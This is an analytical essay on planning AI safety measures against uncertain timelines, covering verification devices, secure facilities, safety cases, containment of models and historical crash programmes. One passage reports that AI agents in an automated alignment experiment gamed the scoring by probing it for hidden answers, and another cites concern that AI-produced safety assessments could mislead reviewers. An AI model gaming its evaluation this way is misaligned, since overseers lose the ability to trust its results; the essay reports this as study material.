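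Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the equivalent result for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately and choose the output by majority vote, hoping that the versions won't all share a mistake. But some inputs are difficult for every programmer, so versions tend to fail together even when the teams work independently. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the failures are independent only if every input is equally likely to cause a randomly chosen version to fail. The deadline corresponds to the input, so separate safety teams would fail independently only if a short deadline were as easy to meet as a long one.

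The direction of the error doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Huseby and Dahl prove this in lecture notes from the University of Oslo for components that are "associated", which is a precise sense of tending to work or fail together. For such components, simple multiplication never overestimates the chance that all of them work, and never underestimates the chance that at least one does. The layers are associated as long as extra time never makes any of them less likely to be ready.

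#### Backups and requirements

The shared deadline lowers the chance of success for a plan whose layers back each other up, so that only one has to work, from an apparent 90.9 per cent to 74.3. For a plan that needs every layer, the true chance is 36.9 per cent rather than 16.6, because the layers are usually all ready in the same futures. Multiplying a long list of separate probabilities can therefore make a detailed plan look more hopeless than it is. A better estimate uses the chance that each step succeeds if the earlier ones have. In the example, that chance rises from 55 per cent for the first layer to 77 for the second and 87 for the third.

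The comparison fixes each layer's average chance of being ready at 55 per cent, so it is not a reason to welcome an uncertain deadline or to add requirements. Nearly all of the 36.9 per cent chance that all three layers are ready comes from the long deadline. If the deadline is short, a plan that needs all three layers works less than 1 per cent of the time, while a plan that needs any one of them works almost half the time. The even odds of a short or long deadline are also an assumption. Raising the chance of a short deadline from 50 to 60 per cent increases the chance that all three layers fail to 30.8 per cent and lowers the chance that all three are ready to 29.6 per cent.

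Adding backups helps less than it appears to when they share a deadline. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, this happens 10 per cent of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing. A shared deadline puts a plan between these extremes. If each of ten layers had a 0.9 chance of succeeding under the original deadline and a 0.2 chance under an earlier one, and the two deadlines were equally likely, all ten would fail 5.4 per cent of the time. That is about 160 times as often as if the layers failed independently.

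Every duration in the three-chain network is fixed, so each chain's chance of finishing on time is 0 with a 24-month deadline and 1 with a 48-month deadline. If the three safeguards were backups for each other, having three would be no better than having one with either deadline.

Fast progress can also make a safeguard ineffective even if it is ready on time. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven ways they might fail, and found that extreme or sudden gains in capability could undermine most of the techniques, including debate and training on human feedback. One technique uses a weaker AI system to train a stronger one, and it may stop working if the stronger system is too far ahead. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiments. If they are right, a planner who counts only late safeguards will underestimate the damage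 from a short timeline.

If the first layer isn't ready in time, the chance that the deadline was short rises from 50 to 89 per cent, which raises the chance that the second layer will also fail from 45 to 72 per cent. A planner who learns that one safeguard has missed its needed-by date because AI advanced faster than expected should immediately check the others, including those whose teams still report being on schedule. If the cause was local, such as a bankrupt supplier, the other teams are as likely to be ready in time as they were before.

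### Telling the causes of joint failure apart

Several safeguards may fail together for any of three reasons: they share a deadline, they lack the same prerequisite, or they need the same staff or money. Any of these can leave several safeguards unfinished on the same day, but they call for different responses.

A missing prerequisite, such as the evaluations that both monitoring and control depend on, is visible in the network. Suppose three layers each have a 90 per cent chance of working if the evaluations exist and no chance if they don't, and the evaluations have a 60 per cent chance of existing in time. Each layer then has a 54 per cent chance of working, almost the same as in the shared-deadline example. The chance that all three fail is about 40 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if they were independent. The general formula still applies, but the variable is whether the evaluations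 exist instead of how much time is available.

A missing prerequisite and a shared deadline produce similar statistics, so the planner has to ask what would have prevented the failure. If finishing the tests would have saved all three layers, the missing prerequisite is the cause. If every layer had everything it needed except time, the deadline caused the failure, and no dependency in the network will explain it. More time helps with a deadline problem, but it helps with missing tests only if somebody can eventually build them.

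An ordinary network also leaves out competition for people or money, because its arrows show only which step needs the result of another. GAO warns that a schedule that omits resources implies an unlimited supply of them. The three-chain network has this flaw. Suppose the same security engineers must design the facility and build the verification prototype, and can't do both at once.

The order in which the engineers do their two jobs decides whether the plan meets a 48-month deadline, although neither job depends on the other's result. If they design the facility first, construction can begin at month 6 and finish at month 30, as before. The engineers then build the prototype between months 6 and 24, technicians finish installing the devices at month 42, and the plan is complete at month 45. Starting with the prototype may seem sensible because it belongs to the longer chain, but the engineers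 would then finish the prototype at month 18 and the facility design at month 24. Construction would finish at month 48 and the plan at month 51.

Hiring more engineers might remove the conflict, but GAO cautions that doubling the staff doesn't necessarily halve an activity's duration. Complex work can even take longer with more people, because they have to coordinate. Some activities take a fixed time regardless of staffing, as in GAO's example of a satellite that has to spend a set number of days in a vacuum chamber. AI verification is also such a small field that a new facility project could end up hiring engineers away from the prototype.

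When safeguards compete for money, the competition can make them less likely to all fail together, as well as more likely. If a budget can finish two layers out of three, concentrating the money leaves one layer unfinished, and spreading it evenly leaves all three about two thirds complete. If the plan needs only one working layer, the planner should concentrate the money. If it needs all three, neither choice is enough, and the planner must find more money, change the plan or get more time.

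### Limits of the calculation

The durations in the network are invented, so its dates have no value as forecasts. A planner can still calculate how wrong the durations would have to be to change a conclusion. A uniform reduction in all of them would have to be at least 38 per cent for the plan to meet the 24-month deadline. If the facility and the safety case took 30 per cent less time, they would be ready for a trial at month 21. Real estimates could easily be wrong by that much. According to GAO, detailed work is often difficult to forecast clearly more than 9 to 12 months ahead, and "More detail does not necessarily mean greater accuracy".

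The dependency arrows may also be wrong. GAO's *Common Barriers to Valid Float* advises that a large negative float, such as −300 days, most likely indicates missing logic or an unrealistic order of work. The verification chain's float is even lower, at −15 months. Such a figure may be real in an AI plan, because nobody chose the deadline. Still, checking the arrows first takes little effort, and one false dependency could account for much of the negative float.

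The calculation also treats a safeguard as worthless until it is finished. If safety rose in proportion to the work done, stopping at month 24 would provide 73 per cent of the safety, and halving the time would lose much less than half. Real safeguards differ in how much protection they give when incomplete. Devices at half of the data centres can monitor that half, though a cheat could move its work to the others. An interpretability method may reveal a serious flaw before anybody has written a safety case. A shielded building without doors gives almost no protection against a spy. The claim that a short timeline destroys most of a plan's value therefore needs an argument about each safeguard, which can't be derived from the network.

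Rework is harder to include because standard project networks contain no cycles, as Hochbaum notes, while hostile testing regularly sends engineers back to an earlier step. Suppose each round of tests has an even chance of finding a serious flaw, and each flaw requires 6 months of redesign and 6 of new tests. On average, one round fails, which raises the expected length of the verification chain from 36 months to 48. A single failure would also use up more than the 9 months of float that the plan had with a 48-month deadline, so the plan's chance of meeting that deadline is at most one half. The chance of three or more failures, which would add at least three years, is one in eight.

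A simulation can handle some of this. In its house-building example, GAO gives rework a 25 per cent chance and lets it extend an activity's remaining duration by up to 35 per cent. Such figures are reasonable where builders know roughly what can go wrong, but they would be guesses for a verification device that must withstand a hostile state.

PERT's history is a warning about how people use such charts. The Navy's Polaris missile programme made PERT famous, but Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, argues that it served as much to protect the programme from outside interference as to manage it. A chapter by Sapolsky is harsher. It concludes that PERT had nothing directly to do with Polaris's technical success, and that the Navy's Special Projects Office, which ran the programme, cultivated the myth that it did.

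Laufer and Russell (2014) quote the interviews behind this judgement. None of the contractors' executives said they had used the data from the original PERT system, and many thought the Navy's technical officers had. The officers denied it and pointed to the programme's evaluators, who pointed to the Navy's representatives at the factories. The representatives also said it must have been someone else.

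This is evidence about one programme's use of PERT, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic of critical paths. DuPont's early trial is better evidence that the method can work, because it found critical deliveries that experienced schedulers had overlooked, though the account comes from the method's inventors. *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution* (Engwall, 2012) identifies three functions that planning techniques can serve: coordinating different groups, winning legitimacy and trust, and helping people picture a predictable future. Groups working on verification, security and interpretability could use a common network to coordinate even if its durations are rough. But a government or funder might look at the same chart and conclude that the future is predictable, when the durations are guesses.

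## Shortening, replacing or reordering the steps

With a 24-month deadline, the illustrative schedule finishes 15 months late. Its verification chain takes 36 months, the secure building and the safety case take 30 each, and a 3-month joint trial can't begin until all of them are ready. A planner can try to save those 15 months by spending more, overlapping steps, accepting substitutes, attempting less or giving work to AI. If these changes don't save enough time, somebody has to move the deadline.

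### What money speeds up

Money helps most when extra people or equipment can work in parallel. Several teams could try different designs for the verification prototype, and twice as many technicians could install devices at twice as many sites. Money helps less with a test that has to run for a fixed time, or with a research problem that nobody knows how to solve.

Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme for COVID-19 vaccines, was well funded. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that about $13 billion had been committed by the end of 2020. One company said that it reviewed its mid-stage trial results in three weeks before starting the final stage, instead of the usual six months. Supply delays were harder to shorten. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had usually arrived within one, because vaccine makers everywhere wanted them. The government used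 the Defense Production Act to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders, and it sped up visas for foreign technicians. By the end of January 2021, companies had still released only 63.7 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, ran into similar limits. The US Department of Energy's official history describes the change in early 1942 from too little money and no deadlines to plenty of money and too little time. When the project ran short of copper for its magnets, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. The project had no similar substitute for the electronic tubes and skilled workers it lacked.

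An AI plan would compete for transformers, secure chips and the few engineers who understand verification. A government can move its order to the front of the queue, but this delays other orders, possibly including those for another safeguard in the same plan.

### Starting before the results are in

Warp Speed saved more time by overlapping steps. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) calls this "at-risk" investment, because the government was paying for vaccines that might not work. Taxpayers didn't always bear this risk. According to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, the government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine.

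The trial stages overlapped too. Every company that had reached the final stage by January 2021 had started it before completing the first stage. Americans received the first authorised doses in December 2020, about a year after research began, whereas a vaccine usually takes a decade or more.

Some dependencies stayed in place. All six companies collected early safety data from a small number of volunteers before they started large trials, and the doses made early stayed in storage until regulators had seen the results, so the overlap put money at risk rather than patients. A planner can check whether the same is true of overlapping steps in an AI transition. Building a shielded room before the chip design is final risks money, but handing research to an AI system before the safety case is finished is more like vaccinating the public before the trial, because it could harm people.

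The largest documented waste came mainly from poor manufacturing rather than failed trials. Staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and another committee reported that nearly 400 million doses were lost because one contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, didn't meet quality standards. The Hill's *Almost 400M COVID vaccine doses destroyed at Emergent BioSolutions facility* breaks this down into about 240 million doses destroyed in late 2020 and early 2021, another 90 million later, and 60 million that would expire in quarantine. Emergent received $330 million before the government ended its contract, according to AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*. Its executives had known about the quality problems for years, so haste didn't create them. But factories were scarce, and a buyer in a hurry is less able to reject a bad one.

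#### Several methods at once

In May 1942 the Manhattan Project's leaders had four ways of making material for a bomb and couldn't tell which would work, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and moved the others to full-scale plants without building pilot plants. On 1 December, the day before Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building for plutonium production.

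The project ended up with three methods of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the kind a bomb needs. The costs here come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and are in dollars of the time.

| Method and plant | Cost to end of 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion, K-25 | $512 million | Engineers struggled to make its filters, so it became a supplier of partly enriched uranium |
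| Electromagnetic separation, Y-12 | $478 million | The first units broke down, and four ran together only in April 1944, four months late |
| Liquid thermal diffusion, S-50 | $16 million | The Army added it as a backup when the other plants were in doubt |

The uranium enrichment methods began as alternatives, any one of which might have been enough. But the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* explains that enriching the uranium for a single bomb took all three plants together. A planner who funds three approaches to verification or interpretability should likewise allow for the possibility that each works only partly and the plan needs all three.

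Skipping the pilot plants caused problems. Y-12's tanks leaked, its welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited its magnets. Groves shut down the first unit in December 1943. The bomb's designers had also warned in July 1943, during construction, that they would need three times as much material as they had estimated. Soon after the war, the government closed S-50 and most of Y-12 because gaseous diffusion was cheaper to run, so roughly half a billion dollars of plant was used for a year or two. The money was spent to get the bomb sooner, and whether it was wasted depends on the value of having the bomb in August 1945 instead of later.

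#### Overlapping steps in the schedule

In the illustrative schedule, technicians could begin installing verification devices at month 18, as soon as the prototype exists, instead of waiting six months for the hostile testing. The chain then takes 18 + 12 = 30 months, and the whole plan takes 33 months.

If the testers find a serious flaw at month 24, engineers need six months to redesign the device. Technicians then restart the installation while the testers check the new version, and they finish at month 42. Without overlap, the same flaw would have pushed installation to month 48. Fast-tracking saves six months whether or not the first design works, but if the design is flawed, the government throws away half the devices needed for a full installation. It would also have to explain to a suspicious rival why the devices in its data centres need replacing.

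### Replacing the slowest chain

Inspectors can do some of the work of devices that aren't ready. Suppose the planner replaces the whole 36-month verification chain with an inspection programme that takes 9 months to set up. This shortens the chain by 27 months but the plan by only 6, because the building and the safety case still need 30 months and the trial adds 3. The plan finishes at month 33, and would do so even if the inspectors were ready on the first day.

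To meet the 24-month deadline, the plan also needs substitutes for the other chains. A secure building used only to run finished models might take 12 months to build and 6 to test. A safety case that relies on containing the model, instead of on knowing its aims, might take 12 months. The building is then the slowest of the three chains, and the plan finishes at 18 + 3 = 21 months, three months before the deadline.

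The company planned to hand its research to an AI system, but these substitutes would leave it with a contained model that it can question but can't develop further. Inspectors without devices can confirm only a full halt, the building can't support work on a new model, and the safety case holds only while the model is too weak to escape. The substitutes work well together, since a model that nobody is allowed to improve is easier to contain. A contained model may still be enough to get through a dangerous period.

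### Attempting less

A planner can also keep the original method but do less of it. A full licence for a vaccine normally requires at least six months of safety data after the last dose, but American regulators authorised the Covid-19 vaccines for emergency use in December 2020 with a median of two months. They had a fair idea of what they were giving up, because most side effects appear within six weeks. The companies kept collecting data after authorisation. One company also skipped the search for the smallest effective dose, accepting that it might use more vaccine than necessary.

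Governments could verify only the largest data centres at first. Suppose technicians can equip those in 4 months and need another 8 for the rest. The verification chain then falls from 36 months to 28, but the plan again takes 33 months unless the planner also shortens the other chains.

It is hard to know how much risk the omission adds. Side effects don't move to wherever doctors aren't looking, but a government that wants to cheat will move its training to the sites an agreement leaves out. Scher and Thiergart warn that improvements in distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites, could let data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. Leaving out small sites may be safe in the first year of an agreement but a serious gap by the third, so a reduced scope needs a deadline for extending it.

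### Giving the work to AI

The most common reason for optimism about short timelines is that AI could do much of the engineering and research in the plan. How much this helps depends on which steps AI speeds up.

Suppose AI makes the 18-month prototype step five times faster and leaves the 6 months of testing and 12 months of installation unchanged. The chain then takes

18 / 5 + 6 + 12 = 21.6 months.

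A fivefold speed-up of the whole chain would have given 36 / 5 = 7.2 months. Even instant prototypes would leave 18 months of testing and installation. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law: the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits how much faster the program can run. If AI attackers also halved the testing, the chain would take 18.6 months.

The plan as a whole gains even less. Even with verification cut to 21.6 months, the building and the safety case keep the plan from finishing before month 33. If AI also designs the building and develops the interpretability method five times faster, the safety-case chain falls to 10.8 months, but the building chain falls only to 25.2 because construction still takes 24 months. The plan then finishes at month 28.2, still four months late.

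#### What the experiments found

IFP cites an Anthropic experiment as evidence that AI can do such research. Although the original experiment measured something slightly different, IFP reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers, and that each side took five to seven days.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems cleverer than themselves. Their score is the share of a gap that a method closes:

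score = (result − weak teacher) / (best possible result − weak teacher).

The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the weak teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and the best possible result were 80 per cent, a score of 0.23 would mean 64.6 per cent and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4 per cent. The score of 0.97 therefore means that the models closed nearly the whole gap between the weak teacher and the best possible result, not that their performance improved by 97 per cent.

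Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, given the researchers' code to build on, then worked for five more days. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

The result is striking, but the problem suited the agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately chose a task with a single objective score, and that most alignment problems are much messier. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some worked out the hidden correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Others noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. None of the researchers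 had predicted these tricks, but they caught and disqualified them.

The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks. The second best worked in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea, in a simple form, so this is weak evidence that such methods can't transfer. But a planner can't yet assume that a discovery made on small models will be ready for a large one.

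*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later covered a wider range of problems. Its agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. On all seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

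#### Work that is hard to check

Both studies gave the agents a score to improve. A safety case requires judgements that have no score, such as how well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in real use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Copies of the same model will also share blind spots, so a thousand of their studies may contain far less independent evidence than they seem to.

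In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, the experiment that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

AI labour is therefore safer to rely on for some chains than for others. A team of attackers can test a tamper-proof case designed by an AI system by trying to open it, but to check an AI system's argument that its successor is trustworthy, people have to follow the argument. In the schedule, AI might cut work on the interpretability method from 24 months to 4.8 but lengthen the review that follows. If the review doubled to 12 months, the chain would still take 16.8 months instead of 30, so AI is well worth using as long as the company doesn't also shorten the review to match the speed of the research.

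#### Help that arrives near the deadline

The calculations so far assume that fast AI is available on the first day. But the AI that could speed up safety research fivefold is close to the AI that the plan is meant to prepare for.

If a fivefold speed-up arrives at month *t*, only the unfinished part of the prototype benefits, and the chain gets shorter by

0.8 × (18 − *t*) months.

Speeding up work on the prototype saves 14.4 months if the speed-up begins on the first day. If it begins at month 15, it saves 2.4 months, and the plan finishes at month 36.6 instead of 39. After month 18 it saves nothing on that step, because the prototype already exists.

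AI also brings the deadline closer. Suppose the schedule has 48 months available, including 9 months of float, and AI doubles the speed of AI progress, the prototype, the building design and the interpretability method. The deadline moves to month 24. The verification and building chains each fall to 27 months, so the plan finishes at month 30. The 9 months of float become a 6-month delay because the safety plan depends more than AI progress does on testing, construction and installation, which AI does not speed up in this example.

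This suggests changing the order of work. A planner who expects strong AI research help in a year should use that year for what AI won't speed up, such as land, power, chip orders, inspectors and law. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an informal plan from early 2025 for a responsible AI company, recommends preparing to get safety research out of AI systems as one of the main early tasks. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing good tests for them. Those tests have to exist before AI systems start doing the research, or the fastest part of the plan will have no reliable measure of progress.

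### Buying time

An international slowdown would add a month of float to all three chains for each month it delayed AI progress, whatever was holding each chain up. But if rival governments insist on verifying the slowdown with the devices in the schedule, it can't start until month 36, a year after the deadline it was meant to postpone.

#### Crude checks first

The 9-month inspection programme is one way out of this circle. If governments halt training at month 9, AI will still be 15 months of progress away from the dangerous level. The full plan requires moving the deadline from month 24 to month 39, so the halt has to last 15 months, until month 24. Progress could then resume while technicians finish installing the devices.

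A leaky halt has to last longer. If secret projects and better algorithms keep progress going at a fraction *r* of its old speed, the halt must last

15 / (1 − *r*) months.

With *r* at one fifth this is almost 19 months, and with *r* at a half it is 30. The 9 months also exclude the negotiations over admitting foreign inspectors.

#### Spending a lead

A company or country that is ahead can slow down without checking on its competitors for as long as its lead lasts. A company with a six-month lead can gain six of the 15 months this way. If inspections have already cut the plan to 33 months, the company needs only nine months, which a one-year lead would cover.

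Scher and Thiergart note that international cooperation might be unnecessary for a while if the United States kept its lead through strong chip export controls and very strong security for model weights. It could then limit frontier AI through domestic law alone. IFP recommends tightening controls on chips and the machines that make them, partly to gain time. Relying on a US lead avoids the dependence on verification but creates a dependence on security, because theft of the best model would end the lead immediately. The secure building is also late in the schedule.

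A company can also use its lead only once. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* considers the extreme case, in which a company stops and lets its rivals overtake it. The company could put all its resources into safety research, and its warnings would become more believable because it had given up its lead. But it would lose most of its influence over what its rivals did next.

#### Preparing the option

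Governments can prepare for a slowdown without deciding on one, which is what the AI companies' employees asked for in their July 2026 letter. IFP proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, write guidelines for a sudden jump in capabilities, without asking anyone to commit to following them. It also wants American officials to use the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly.

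Preparation gives governments more time to decide. In the schedule, a full halt has to begin by month 24. If an inspection programme takes 9 months to set up, governments have to decide by month 15. If they have already trained the inspectors and drawn up a register of chips, so that setup takes only 3 months, they can wait until month 21 and decide with six more months of evidence.

Preparation alone doesn't slow AI development, so it has to be combined with other measures. A leading company could use its lead to slow down while governments negotiate, trained inspectors could confirm a temporary halt, and devices could later allow a narrower limit to replace the halt. This seems the most realistic approach because no stage has to wait for perfect verification. It is weakest at the handover from the company to governments, because if negotiations outlast the lead, the company will have given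 up its advantage without stopping the race.

### Objections

The obvious objection is cost. The $13 billion spent on Warp Speed could be justified by comparison with the more than $2 trillion in pandemic relief that Congress had already passed. That argument is weaker for advanced AI, because the harm is mostly in the future and people disagree about its size. But the early stages of preparation cost far less than the late ones, and many have other uses. Better security for AI companies easily passes IFP's test of being worthwhile even if the risk turns out to be low. A full-scale secure site costing tens of billions of dollars does not pass, at least until somebody has tested a smaller one.

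A slowdown would also delay the benefits of better AI, which IFP expects to include faster economic growth and new cures. A treatment that arrived a year later would come too late for some people. IFP answers that pacing needn't slow innovation overall, because companies could move chips and staff from automated AI research to applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Progress under a limit on automated AI research might still be faster than today's. I don't think this fully answers the objection, because a limit that narrow requires the devices. The crude halt that could begin soonest would leave existing models in use but stop all new ones, including those meant for medicine. Its supporters have to defend it as temporary, and ending it would depend on the devices.

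The most serious worry is that a government with the authority to stop training runs could use it to favour friendly companies or punish critics. Haste and secrecy make this easier. According to the Department of Energy's history, one advantage of the Manhattan Project's secrecy was that its leaders could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, which is close to what people fear in peacetime.

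IFP wants its early measures to avoid this danger. Legislators can limit emergency powers by defining the trigger in advance, letting courts review each use and making the powers expire. However, *Maintaining Warp Speed* argues that the vaccine programme failed to prepare for later needs because it was temporary, reactive and specific to one disease. A legislature could let the power to halt training expire while keeping the inspectors, engineers and test equipment, which are slow to replace and can't coerce anyone by themselves. Doing nothing also puts liberty at risk, since a company that automated its research in private could gain a great deal of unaccountable power.

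### Choosing what to start now

A planner with a limited budget can't start every step, and doesn't need to. The first job is to identify the steps whose latest possible start date has passed or is close, assuming a cautiously early deadline.

The case for starting an urgent step immediately is stronger if it takes a long time and neither money nor AI can later shorten it by much. It is also stronger if the step would be useful under several plans, such as a treaty, a national law or a company acting alone, and if little would be lost by abandoning it should the forecast change.

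| Step | Long? | Hard to speed up later? | Useful under several plans? | Cheap to abandon? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and verification features in new chips | Yes | Yes, after the design goes to the factory | Yes | Fairly | Start now |
| Design, site and power for a secure building | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before construction | Start now |
| Building the full-scale site | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Decide after the design and early tests |
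| Prototype devices and attacks on them | Yes | Partly, as testing comes in rounds | Yes, if the devices are general | Yes | Start now |
| Installing devices everywhere | About a year | No | Mainly under a treaty | No | Prepare suppliers, then wait |
| Chip register and trained inspectors | Under a year | No | Yes | Yes | Start now, as a substitute |
| Tests for judging AI-made safety research | Uncertain | Partly | Yes | Yes | Start now |
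| Writing the safety case for a future model | Months | No | Only for that model | Yes | Wait for the model |

The register and the inspectors don't meet the length criterion, but they are cheap and a halt can't begin without them. The full-scale site is the hardest choice because it is both slow and expensive. A planner can split the project at the point where abandoning it would become much more expensive. Feasibility work, an option on the land and an application for grid power cost little compared with construction, and can begin before anyone has decided to build. The planner should then set a date for that decision by working back from the earliest credible deadline. Otherwise the project can stay in its first stage until there is no longer time to build the site.
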